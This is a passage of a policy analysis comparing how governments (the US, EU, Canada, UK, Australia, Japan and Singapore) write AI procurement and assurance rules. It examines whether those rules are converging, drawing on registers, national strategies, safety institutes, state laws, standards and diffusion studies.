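The remedies are quick but limited. The government can suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. Contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and they have seven days to report a material change that increases bias or weakens safety guardrails. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25 per cent of the value of the affected order.

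GSA's clause gives the government a much stronger position than the energy department's, which leaves most testing to the contractor. But it gives only a right to test, and an agency with no testers may never use it. Under the June draft, the government had to reveal its benchmarks only when it relied on them to act against a supplier, so a company that passes such a test learns little that it could show to a ministry in Ottawa or Tokyo.

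### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has also sought assurance without a contract. On 29 September 2026 the president and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

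The timing is awkward because an auditor hired in December will have no common minimum to check a company against until a month later. The audit's value also depends on how much the auditors can see, since a company could keep its word with an audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels.

A pledge can cover more than a contract term because it can apply to a whole company, whatever that company sells to the government. It could therefore cover unreleased models, which are hard to cover with a purchasing rule. But if a signatory does nothing, there is no payment to withhold or order to cancel. The pledge also does not bind subcontractors, and a signatory can withdraw.

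The law does give a pledge some force. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor. An agency could also require the audit in a solicitation, and a bidder that had made the pledge would then owe the audit under the contract.

### Where the use of the system triggers the rule

American purchasing rules apply to a product because it is a language model, while those in the European Union and Canada depend more on how officials use the product.

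The EU's AI Act (2024) sets its heaviest duties for high-risk uses, which include deciding who receives public benefits, screening job applicants and several kinds of police and border work. The company that provides such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of the training data and write technical documentation. It must also build in logging and human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The system then goes through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements. The company does this check itself for most of the listed uses. Outside bodies do it mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need an independent certificate.

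Under the Act, before a public authority first uses most kinds of high-risk system, it must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. It must also register its use in an EU database, and it may not use a system that the provider should have registered there but has not. In effect, registration becomes a procurement criterion even if it is not in the contract. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million, many times what an agency could recover on an ordinary order under GSA's clause.

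Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions. Until the duties apply, a public buyer that wants the evidence has to ask for it in the contract.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI grew out of terms first written for the city of Amsterdam. The March 2025 version has a full form for high-risk systems and a lighter one for everything else. A buyer that attaches the full form to a contract obliges the supplier to do roughly what the AI Act would require by law. Unlike American terms, the full form also requires the supplier to help the public body explain to an individual how the system contributed to a decision about them, and to cooperate if the buyer arranges an audit.

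The clauses are voluntary and don't cover payment, liability or intellectual property, so the penalty for breaking them depends on the rest of the contract. If one city sets heavy damages and another sets none, the same clauses could put very different amounts of pressure on the same supplier.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, applies when a federal department uses an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. The department, not the supplier, completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which rates the system from level I to level IV by how serious and reversible its effects on people could be. The department publishes the result and, for systems rated level II or higher, must also get a peer review from qualified experts, who can come from a university, a specialist firm or another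 part of government.

The directive affects suppliers by requiring departments that license proprietary software to keep the government's right to access and test its components, and to have outsiders review them where necessary. If a department ignores the directive, the department and its officials face the consequences. A supplier loses money only if the contract itself provides for it.

Suppose a company sells benefits offices in Washington, Ottawa and Madrid a chatbot that helps staff write letters and a statistical model, trained on past claims, that estimates whether applicants qualify. US rules for language models cover the chatbot but do not automatically cover the statistical model, which cannot generate text. Canadian and Spanish officials would worry much more about the model than the chatbot. US agencies must separately assess high-impact AI, so they would still examine the statistical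 model, but its supplier would not have to provide the four documents required under M-26-04.

### Guidance, optional clauses and voluntary tests

The British government's Procurement Policy Note 017, issued in February 2025, suggests wording for asking bidders whether they used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to deliver the service. These questions are optional, but under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Departments have to get much of that information from their suppliers, so a sensible buyer writes the duty to provide it into the contract. If a supplier commits a serious breach, British law allows public bodies to exclude it from later competitions as well as to use the ordinary contract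 remedies.

Australia also separates what agencies must do from what suppliers might have to promise. Under a policy in force since December 2025, agencies must assess the impact of AI uses that meet certain risk criteria. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology policy for the federal government, publishes model clauses that agencies may add to contracts. Some cover the purchase of AI systems. Others cover suppliers that use AI to provide another service, such as a consultant who drafts reports with a chatbot. GSA's October clause largely excludes such consultants because GSA exempted contractors' internal use of AI.

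Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline on buying and using generative AI in May 2025. Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, officials judge whether a planned use is high-risk, and an expert advisory board considers the riskier projects. The guideline includes separate checklists for procurement and contracts, so ministries start from the same questions. As in Canada, the rules bind the buyer, who then decides what to require of the supplier.

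Singapore has put more effort into testing tools than into contract terms. AI Verify, which its media and technology regulator launched in 2022, combines a testing framework with software that companies can run on their own systems. A company that uses it gets a report to show its customers, but the framework is voluntary and has no pass mark. A procurement officer who asked for the report would still have to decide what result was good enough.

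### The texts side by side

The table compares the texts on the same four points. For the GSA clause it shows the October version.

| Text | Trigger | Evidence | Who checks | If the supplier falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: M-26-04 | Agency buys a language model | Four minimum documents; more on request | The buying agency, mostly on paper | Termination for default if the supplier refuses to correct a failure |
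| US: GSA clause | Agency buys a product with a language model as a material feature, and the model handles government data | Documents on request; notice of violations and harmful changes | Government may run its own tests | Suspension at any time; removal costs of up to 25 per cent of the order |
| EU: AI Act | High-risk use | Technical documentation, conformity assessment, registration | Usually the provider itself; regulators can inspect | Fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
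| EU: model clauses | Buyer chooses to attach them | Similar to the Act, plus help with explaining decisions | Buyer, or an auditor it appoints | Depends on the rest of the contract |
| UK | Buyer chooses to ask about AI; influential public-sector tools | Answers on AI use; information for a public record | The department | Ordinary contract remedies; possible exclusion from later bids |
| Canada | System makes or supports administrative decisions | Impact assessment by the department; access to components | Peer reviewers from level II upwards | Consequences fall on the department |
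| Australia | AI use meets risk criteria; buyer attaches clauses | Impact assessment by the agency; whatever the clauses require | The agency | Ordinary contract remedies |
| Japan | Ministry buys or uses generative AI | Answers to the buyer's checklists | The ministry; an advisory board for riskier projects | Depends on the contract |
| Singapore: AI Verify | Company volunteers | Report of its own tests | The company | None |

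Most of these governments expect a written account of what the system does and where it fails, a person who can step in, and enough information from the supplier for an official to ask sensible questions. In almost every row of the table, the evidence comes from the supplier or the buyer. Canada's peer review is the clearest case of a required, routine check by someone else, and even that reviewer may be a civil servant. The governments agree a good deal on documents but very little on who should check them, and no text in the table obliges a buyer to accept another country's check.

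When requirements differ only in degree, a supplier can satisfy them all by meeting the strictest one. GSA's clause gives a contractor seven days to report a harmful change, while the AI Act generally gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system. The two deadlines concern different events, but a company that reports everything within seven days will rarely miss either. Similarly, a supplier can draw several short documents from one long technical file. This approach does not work when governments require different kinds of review, because even the most demanding peer review in Canada does not count as a European conformity assessment.

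A few EU and US terms are in tension. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and address biases in their training data that could lead to discrimination. The June draft of GSA's clause listed the selection of training data and fine-tuning among the ways a contractor might introduce ideological dogma. A company that rebalanced its data so that a recruitment tool treated women fairly would have done what European law requires, but under that draft it might have had to persuade an American official that fairness was its only motive. The two rules do not strictly contradict each other, because correcting an error in the data differs from taking a partisan position. GSA's October wording makes a dispute less likely, but OMB's memorandum and the energy department's clause still contain the neutrality principle.

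Preferences about nationality are harder to reconcile, because a company can't change who owns it by showing that its model is safe. These preferences now mainly disadvantage foreign developers selling to the US government. An American developer can satisfy the US origin terms and still sell to the Canadian or Spanish government. If another government adopted a matching preference for its own developers, no single model could fully satisfy both, even if the two governments agreed on every test.

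None of the similarities in the table proves that one government borrowed from another. Developers were publishing system cards before OMB asked for them, so a second government that requires one may be asking for a document it already knows exists. Governments also draw on the same published frameworks. Crowell & Moring trace the four supply-chain roles in GSA's June draft to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. If a Japanese contract used the same four roles, its drafters might have taken them from NIST without ever seeing GSA's clause. Evidence of copying would have to come from something less widely available, such as an odd phrase or a mistake that appears in both texts, or from drafting papers in which officials name the text they worked from.

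## Whether AI rules are growing more alike, and who copied whom

Contract terms that look alike today may have looked just as alike two years ago, so showing convergence requires texts from several dates. Contracts for AI are hard to collect in bulk, so researchers have instead compared documents that governments already publish, such as registers of the AI systems they use, national AI strategies, laws and policy statements. These documents indicate which ideas about AI spread easily and how far governments agree on details as well as principles, although none of them is a purchasing rule.

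### Registers of government AI

A public register lists the AI systems a government uses, with a few facts about each. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 entries covering 72 countries. Some registers belong to a single country, and others pool entries from many. The paper groups the information requested in the registers into 23 harmonised fields, such as the responsible office and whether a person reviews the system's decisions, and records which fields each register contains.

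They then used Jaccard similarity to measure how alike any two registers are. It divides the number of fields that both registers contain by the number that at least one contains. Suppose Norland's register has four fields (name, office, purpose and supplier) and Estmark's has three (name, office and contact address). They share two fields and use five between them, so their similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. Scores range from 0 (no shared fields) to 1 (identical fields).

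The average similarity across the 120 pairs of the 16 registers was 0.53, with a range from 0.21 to 0.85. Much of this similarity is unavoidable because the registers share basic fields. All 16 list the system's name and the responsible organisation, 15 list the type of technology, and 14 list a description and whether the system is in use, in testing or retired. The average register has about 12 of the 23 fields. If every register had the same five basic fields and seven others chosen at random, the average similarity would still be a little under 0.5, without any government having looked at another's list.

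Das and Guha used the registers' starting dates to look for signs of diffusion. If governments borrow from whatever is current, registers that started at about the same time should be more alike. The 82 pairs that started within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, against 0.504 for the other 38. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly shuffled the starting years among the registers and recalculated it. A gap at least as large turned up in about 18 per cent of the shuffles (p = 0.184), too often to count as evidence of a pattern.

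However, this result is weak evidence against copying. The test compares adoption dates and includes each register only once, as it stood in mid-2026, so it cannot detect registers that have grown more alike since they began. It is also better at detecting emulation, which should happen quickly, than learning. For example, a government might wait five years and then copy an old register that had worked well. Das and Guha would have counted those two registers as a pair with distant adoption dates, and their likeness would have narrowed the difference in similarity that the test looks for between close and distant pairs. With only 16 registers, the test could also easily miss a modest effect.

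The individual pairs are also hard to interpret. Chile and Colombia have the most similar registers, as one would expect of two countries in the same region. But the next closest match is between Mexico's register and Public Sector Tech Watch, a collection of European cases. Das and Guha found no regional groups overall.

They found that only the French and American registers have a field for external evaluation, and only the Dutch and American ones have one for risks. The American register is the broadest, with 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies filled in each field for only about 55 per cent of the entries. Registers are disclosure tools, and agencies usually complete them after choosing a supplier. A government might demand an audit in its contracts without mentioning it in its register, so the rarity of that field is at most weak evidence that few buyers ask for an external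 evaluation.

### Strategies and shared vocabulary

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, so strategies go back further than registers. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) covers 74 national strategies and three regional ones, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. Faveri and Bhasin listed the strategies' goals, approaches and principles, then checked every strategy for each one.

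Of the 74 national strategies, 71 included support for national AI research and 68 included ethical use of AI. Only 23 listed human rights as a goal, and only 15 listed national security. Fewer than 30 proposed public consultations, and fewer than 30 emphasized laws and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments have converged strongly on economic aims and the language of ethics but diverge on human rights, public participation and the dignity of individuals.

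How often a subject appears in AI strategies is a poor guide to whether they agree on it. Two strategies picked at random have a 92 per cent chance of treating research the same way, because nearly all support it. For national security the chance is 67 per cent, because most strategies leave it out, and two that both omit a subject do not disagree about it. For human rights it is 57 per cent, close to the lowest possible. The contrast Faveri and Bhasin draw therefore holds for human rights, but less well for national security.

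The evidence for change over time is even weaker. Faveri and Bhasin counted how many strategies from each year contained each item, and report that convergence sped up after 2020. But governments published 18 of these strategies in 2019 and only five in 2022, so the counts rise and fall with the number of documents. They acknowledge the problem, and did not use percentages because some years had so few strategies. If almost every strategy has praised ethical AI since 2017, the strategies are alike on that point but have not converged. The sample also leaves out 11 strategies that were not in English, and governments that publish in English may well read one another's strategies more.

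In the regional comparison, African countries' strategies matched their regional strategy most closely. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists used the African Union's document as a blueprint, which would be emulation or a limited kind of learning. However, several members, including Mauritius and Egypt, already had strategies when the African Union adopted its own in July 2024, so the Union may have borrowed some ideas from its members. The Nordic-Baltic countries share ethical commitments with their regional strategy but few of its practical measures.

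A different method produced similar regional groupings. *Global cooperation on AI governance under way* (Singh, 2026) describes a project that used software to group more than 70 strategies by topic. European Union countries formed one cluster and Latin American countries another, with Spain in both, while neither the United States nor China was close to any other country. Singh takes this as evidence that countries learn from and emulate one another. The clusters are consistent with that, but countries with similar economies or a common language might also write similar plans independently.

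Governments that use the same words might not mean the same thing by them. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China, dated between 2023 and 2025. They recorded which words appeared together in a sliding 15-word window and scored each pair on a scale where 0 means that the two words appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 means that they always appear together. The table gives the word most strongly tied to "safety" in each set of texts.

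| Texts | Word most closely tied to "safety" | Score | Windows containing that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | health | 0.52 | 975 |
| United States | robustness | 0.38 | 15 |
| China | stability | 0.24 | 135 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the European Union, the United States and China use the same terms to mean different things. European law treats AI as a product that must not harm people's health or rights, and relies on conformity assessment. American policy treats safety as an engineering property, managed separately in sectors such as education, employment and finance. Chinese policy links safety to social order and concentrates on labelling generated content and controlling what services produce. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustment alone cannot overcome it.

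Three governments could each ask a supplier for "evidence of safety" and expect different things. One might want an analysis of harm to patients, another the results of stress tests, and another proof that the system refuses politically sensitive requests. All three clauses would look the same in a study that counted words.

The American result is fragile, though. The window moves one word at a time, so a single use of a word appears in 15 successive windows, and one mention of "robustness" would produce all 15 windows in the table. "Health" must appear at least 65 times in the European texts, so the European finding is much better supported. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which English-language policy usually separates, so part of the difference is a matter of translation. The American texts include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President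 Trump rescinded in January 2025.

Guo and Zhang also caution that they studied texts rather than enforcement, so practice may differ more or less than the wording does. Their claim that agreement is structurally out of reach goes further than their data support. For example, a test of whether a chatbot leaks taxpayers' data measures the same thing in Washington and Beijing, even if the two governments define safety differently.

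### From Amsterdam to Brussels and back to the city hall

Resemblance alone cannot prove borrowing, but the people who drafted the European Union's model clauses for buying AI named their source.

Amsterdam began writing standard terms for buying algorithmic systems in late 2019, according to the project's own account, *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*. The city wanted to turn ethics guidelines, including those of an expert group that advised the European Commission, into contract terms. Suppliers always had to give information about a system's purpose, data and development, but the city could see trade secrets such as source code only in an audit or when it needed them to explain a decision. Suppliers also had to help the city explain to residents how an algorithm had reached decisions about them. In 2020, Amsterdam, Helsinki and three other organisations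 asked the Commission to develop common European requirements for buying such systems.

The first public European draft, *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Naves, 2023), appeared in September 2023. According to its introduction, the clauses were based on Amsterdam's and took much of their content from the Commission's proposed AI Act. Jeroen Naves, a lawyer at the Dutch firm Pels Rijcken, had given more detail in slides for a workshop four months earlier, *Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI* (2023). The slides show that the sections on risk management, documentation and the supplier's duties follow the proposed Act, while the provision on explaining decisions and the section on rights to data sets come from Amsterdam. Naves and the Amsterdam official who managed the city's public technology programme also produced a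 joint slide deck, *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* (Prinsen and Naves, 2023).

According to CIDOB's *AI Contract clauses for the Procurement of European Public Authorities*, several networks of European cities also worked on the clauses with Pels Rijcken and DG GROW, the Commission department responsible for the single market.

This record is enough to rule out independent invention without a statistical test. Naves dates the Amsterdam clauses to 2018, but according to the city, the work started in late 2019. This discrepancy could help to trace later copies, because a government elsewhere that credited "Amsterdam's 2018 clauses" would probably have taken them from the European draft.

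The mechanism looks like emulation, carried by a small professional community. Coercion does not fit, because the clauses are voluntary and a city has no power over the Commission. Competition doesn't fit either, since the two were not competing for suppliers or investment. There was some learning, because Naves's workshops gathered participants' views on whether the clauses were practicable, and Dutch public bodies that used Amsterdam's terms were collecting feedback from suppliers. But feedback on whether the terms were workable could not show whether decisions about residents had become fairer or more accurate. The direction is also unusual, since emulation theory predicts that small governments will copy large ones.

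Amsterdam's influence has since weakened. The current version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), no longer credits the city in its opening. In the 2023 draft, the supplier's quality management system and conformity assessment were optional, and the duty to help explain individual decisions was standard. Now quality management and conformity assessment, which come from the AI Act, are standard, and buyers may leave out the explanation duty, which came from Amsterdam. The section on data sets remains, and most of the other wording changed little, but a city that accepts the defaults now gets a contract closer to the AI Act and further from Amsterdam's original aims.

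### AI safety institutes and their new names

Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and the United States announced its own at the same time. A year later the institutes had an international network. The British press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain and write that British officials often helped set them up.

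Governments are unlikely to have founded these bodies independently, partly because of the British help. They all saw the same chatbots arrive in the same year, which might have led each to act alone, but they would then have had little reason to choose the same name and the same unusual design, a technical office that tests models and has no power to regulate them.

The speed at which governments set up the institutes points to emulation. Most of the institutes appeared before anyone could know whether government testing makes AI safer, so there were few results to learn from. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments also signed a statement of intent to support such institutes and build links between them. The statement carried no penalty or reward, so it was not coercion in the usual sense, though a government that had signed would have found it awkward to do nothing.

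Germany joined late, for a mixture of reasons. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, report that the country's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, which fulfilled the Seoul commitment and drew on the British example. The commitment was already two years old, so it does not explain the timing. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, points to a public debate over whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, against the financial system. This shock seems to explain the timing, while the British example explains the institute's form. However, the government also drew the first staff from two existing agencies, the cybersecurity office and the network regulator, which is roughly what one would expect if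 it had solved the problem by itself.

The institutes and their network changed their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, a change that BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* links to a sharper focus on national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, under a new president. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and MLex's headline, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, presented this as part of a trend.

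All three bodies dropped "safety" from their names but replaced it with different words, and each had its own reasons. Britain had moved closer to its security agencies. The new American administration disliked the word. The network included both countries and could hardly keep a name that its two best-known members had abandoned. The earlier changes may have influenced the later ones, but nobody has produced a document in which officials say so. Internal messages about the choice of names would settle the question.

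The members' technical work has become more alike, though the renaming makes this easy to overlook. In its *Mission Statement*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". Under its new name, the network published a list of agreed practices for automated evaluations, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as building on an American document, NIST AI 800-2.

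The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, how to get a model to perform at its best, and how to make evaluations comparable, including the settings for generating outputs and the criteria for scoring them. Norland and Estmark differed on these points when one allowed an attacker a single try and the other allowed ten. This is the closest any AI case comes to convergence on test methods. Learning is more plausible here than elsewhere because testers can find out within weeks whether a method gives stable results, and can try it on the same models as their foreign colleagues.

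Buyers do not have to follow the guidance, however, and the AI Security Institute's summary mentions neither pass marks nor any promise to accept another member's results. One of the network's discussions suggests why that promise would be hard to make. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons, because publication could help attackers or let developers train on the answers. If they did, a ministry in another country would have to trust a result it could not check.

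### California, New York and Illinois

The American states' frontier AI laws include a rare case of a text that was revised after its first draft to be closer to another. These laws are statutes rather than buying rules, but their drafting history is unusually easy to follow.

California's and New York's AI safety bills drew on common material. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As passed, it covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models, and it prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. Its main duties apply to developers with annual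 revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended act uses California's revenue threshold and drops the ban on risky releases. New York kept a few features of its own, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in its financial regulator. Hochul said that the law built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the leading technology states.

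The two texts were different in June and much more alike in December, and the governor named California's law as the model. This rules out independent invention for the amended version, but not for the original bill, whose similarity to California's law could come from the vetoed bill.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law uses the same revenue threshold, and its maximum penalties for first and later violations match those in New York's amended act, whereas California's law has a single maximum of $1 million per violation. Nothing about AI dictates New York's sums, so the match suggests that the Illinois drafters consulted New York's text. Illinois's main addition is the independent audit.

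Learning cannot explain New York's change, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and nobody had yet seen it work. Competition, in which governments match each other's rules to keep costs down for companies they all want, fits better. The same few developers fall under both laws, and Hochul's talk of a common benchmark was partly addressed to them. Emulation is also possible, since most of these companies are based in California and other states often treat it as a leader on technology. There was some federal pressure too. In the same month as New York's change, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and a governor might have thought a law like California's would be easier to defend. The record of the negotiations would help separate these explanations, particularly if it showed whether developers had asked for California's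 wording.

### Standards that several governments share

Two governments can also end up with the same requirement because both took it from a standards body. Much of the similarity among AI rules probably arises this way, and it is easy to trace because standards are numbered.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by the two main international standards organisations, sets out how a company should manage its AI work. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it as the first AI management standard that companies can be certified against. The standard contains 38 controls, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly checks. A buyer in any country can ask for a certificate. It covers the supplier's processes, so it shows that the supplier reviews risks regularly and has assigned someone to do it, but not that the chatbot on offer passed any particular test.

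Consultants, standards bodies and companies have published many mappings, which are tables that match equivalent parts of ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. One row might match the ISO standard's impact assessment with the AI Act's article on risk management and the part of NIST's framework about understanding a system's context. A company that has done the work for one framework can then see where it might count toward the others.

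Dhiman considers such tables useful but sometimes misleading, because they hide differences of substance. The AI Act is binding law and applies to a system according to its purpose. NIST's framework is voluntary advice about managing risk and offers no certificate. The ISO standard is also voluntary, but it applies to the whole organisation. They also define risk differently. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness is normally high-risk under the Act because the Act lists that use, whereas a company following NIST's framework would measure the likelihood and severity of harm in its own setting and might find both to be low. A table row that pairs the two risk assessments correctly shows that they cover the same subject, but a reader would be wrong to infer that one can replace the other.

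Governments can give mappings legal force. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have let companies cite compliance with NIST's framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 in their defence in state court, but Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026. Dhiman adds that American agencies increasingly treat NIST's framework as an expected baseline in procurement, although it remains voluntary. Non-binding NIST texts have also shaped the evaluation guidance from the network of institutes and the supply-chain roles in GSA's June draft. NIST's documents are attractive because they are free and detailed, and drafters who are short of time can justify using them.

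In Europe, AI rules are formally linked to international standards. The AI Act states what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves much of the detail to European standards bodies. Once the Commission cites one of their standards in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. Hennessy and Mügge explain in *European standardization in flux* that agreements signed in Vienna and Frankfurt let the European bodies adopt international standards with or without changes. World Trade Organization rules also favour international standards as the basis for national technical regulations.

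Hennessy and Mügge counted AI standards projects as of November 2025. The European standards bodies' joint AI committee had 40 under way or finished, and intended 31 of them to become harmonised standards. The international committee had 82, about 20 of which overlapped with the European programme. That committee's 51 participating members include American and Chinese standards bodies, and some experts sit on both committees. A good deal of the technical content is moving into Europe, whereas the Brussels effect would lead one to expect European rules to spread outwards.

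European officials help shape and vet AI standards. Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission was exceptionally involved in working groups, especially on fundamental rights, and consultants check each draft against the law before the Commission cites it. For quality management, the European committee has been drafting a separate standard, prEN 18286, instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001, because the AI Act requires a system that keeps a particular product compliant. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's high-risk duties, as the Commission had proposed, which gives the committees more time.

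Standards bodies spread requirements mainly through harmonisation, or deliberate agreement, helped by normative pressure from shared experts. EU law adds an incentive to follow harmonised standards, since a company that ignores one has to prove compliance some other way. Independent invention is easy to rule out when two governments cite the same document, and the European bodies keep an international standard's number when they adopt it, which makes the source clear. It is harder to rule out when a rule only resembles a standard. An official in Estmark who requires "a documented process for managing AI risk" may have read ISO/IEC 42001 or may have come up with the requirement independently.

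Two governments can also cite the same standard and still set different requirements. The international and European committees are both writing standards on unwanted bias in machine learning, which can specify what a tester should measure and how to record it. But how much bias is acceptable is an ethical question, as Hennessy and Mügge point out, and technical experts have no special authority to answer it. For a benefits system, Norland could allow error rates for men and women to differ by up to two percentage points, while Estmark could allow five. If a supplier's system showed a three-point difference, both governments would receive the same test report, but only Estmark would buy the system.

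## Statistical studies of how earlier standards spread

Most government rules for buying AI date from 2025 or later, too recent for statistics on who followed whom. Researchers have tracked older standards, including smoking laws, quality certificates and green-building rules, through hundreds or thousands of adoptions and estimated how much earlier adopters influenced later ones.

### Estimating the yearly chance of adopting

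The usual method is event-history analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. A researcher follows each government year by year until it adopts the policy, then drops it from the data, because it can adopt for the first time only once. A government that never adopts stays in to the end, and every year it holds out counts as evidence. One common form of the model is:

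hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) exp(βxᵢ + ρ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ)

Here hᵢ(t) is the chance that government i adopts in year t if it has not already done so. (Strictly it is a rate, but the two are almost equal when the yearly chance is small.) The baseline h₀(t) is the same for all governments and can rise in a year when, say, a disaster makes the news. The term xᵢ is a characteristic of government i, such as its wealth, and β is the effect of that characteristic. For every other government j, yⱼ is 1 if it has adopted and 0 if it has not, and wᵢⱼ is the weight it carries for government i. The term ρ is how strongly governments respond to their peers. If each government's weights add up to 1, the sum is the weighted share of its peers that have adopted.

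Suppose Estmark has four equally important trading partners and one of them requires audits of AI suppliers, so the weighted share is 0.25. If two more partners adopt the rule, the share rises to 0.75. With ρ = 1.4, Estmark's chance of adopting the rule in a given year is multiplied by exp(1.4 × 0.5), or about 2, so a 5 per cent chance becomes about 10 per cent.

The researcher chooses the weights, and that choice reflects an assumption about which countries' adoptions matter. Suppose Estmark sends 60 per cent of its exports to Norland and 40 per cent to Osterland, but shares a language only with Osterland. If only Norland has adopted, the weighted share is 0.6 when the weights follow exports and 0 when they follow language. Researchers can test which weights better predict real adoptions. *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000*, for example, tests several networks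 of countries against one another.

A high ρ does not identify the mechanism, though. Gilardi (2010) found that the evidence in this field was usually too ambiguous to distinguish between learning, competition and emulation.

### Smoking laws in American cities

Shipan and Volden tried to separate the mechanisms by measuring each one differently. They studied three kinds of law in the largest American cities from 1975 to 2000: those restricting smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. Their data had one record for each city, year and kind of law until the city adopted such a law. In an average year a city had about a 1.5 per cent chance of adopting any one of the laws.

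They measured learning by the share of the state's population that already lived in cities with the law. For competition, they divided the total population of cities within ten miles that lacked the law by the city's own population, on the theory that a restaurant owner would worry about smokers driving to the next town. They measured imitation by whether the nearest larger city had adopted the law. Coercion came from the state, which could pass its own law or bar cities from passing theirs.

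They estimated the effect of each mechanism separately, then estimated all the effects together. The table converts their coefficients into changes in the odds of adoption. Because the probability of adoption is so small, these are nearly the same as changes in the probability.

| Mechanism | Change in the city's situation | Odds, mechanism alone | Odds, all mechanisms together |
|---|---|---|---|
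| Learning | Share of state population covered rises by ten percentage points | 49% higher | 38% higher |
| Competition | Nearby population without the law, relative to the city's own, rises by one standard deviation | 33% lower | 26% lower |
| Imitation | Nearest larger city has the law | About three times as high | 58% higher |
| Coercion | State passes a similar law | 26% lower | 29% lower |
| Coercion | State bars local laws | 94% lower | 94% lower |

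The apparent effect of imitation shrinks most. A study of larger neighbours alone would have suggested that their example tripled a city's odds of adopting the law, but much of that increase came with the law's spread across the state. Shipan and Volden call this wider effect learning, but their measure records how many people the laws covered, not whether any official studied the results. The coefficient would have been similar if cities had followed a fashion or responded to the same statewide campaign.

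The example of a larger neighbour had less effect on bigger cities. It raised the odds of adoption by 59 per cent for a city of 50,000 people and 34 per cent for a city of 500,000, and the effect vanished at about 1.2 million. The fear of losing business disappeared at a much smaller size, around 147,000 for two neighbouring cities of equal size. Large cities also responded more to the spread of laws across their state.

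This pattern probably applies to AI better than the percentages do. A small ministry without testers has more reason than a large one to copy a bigger buyer and to fear that suppliers will go elsewhere. The percentages come from cities that shared a national press, and governments in different countries do not share one.

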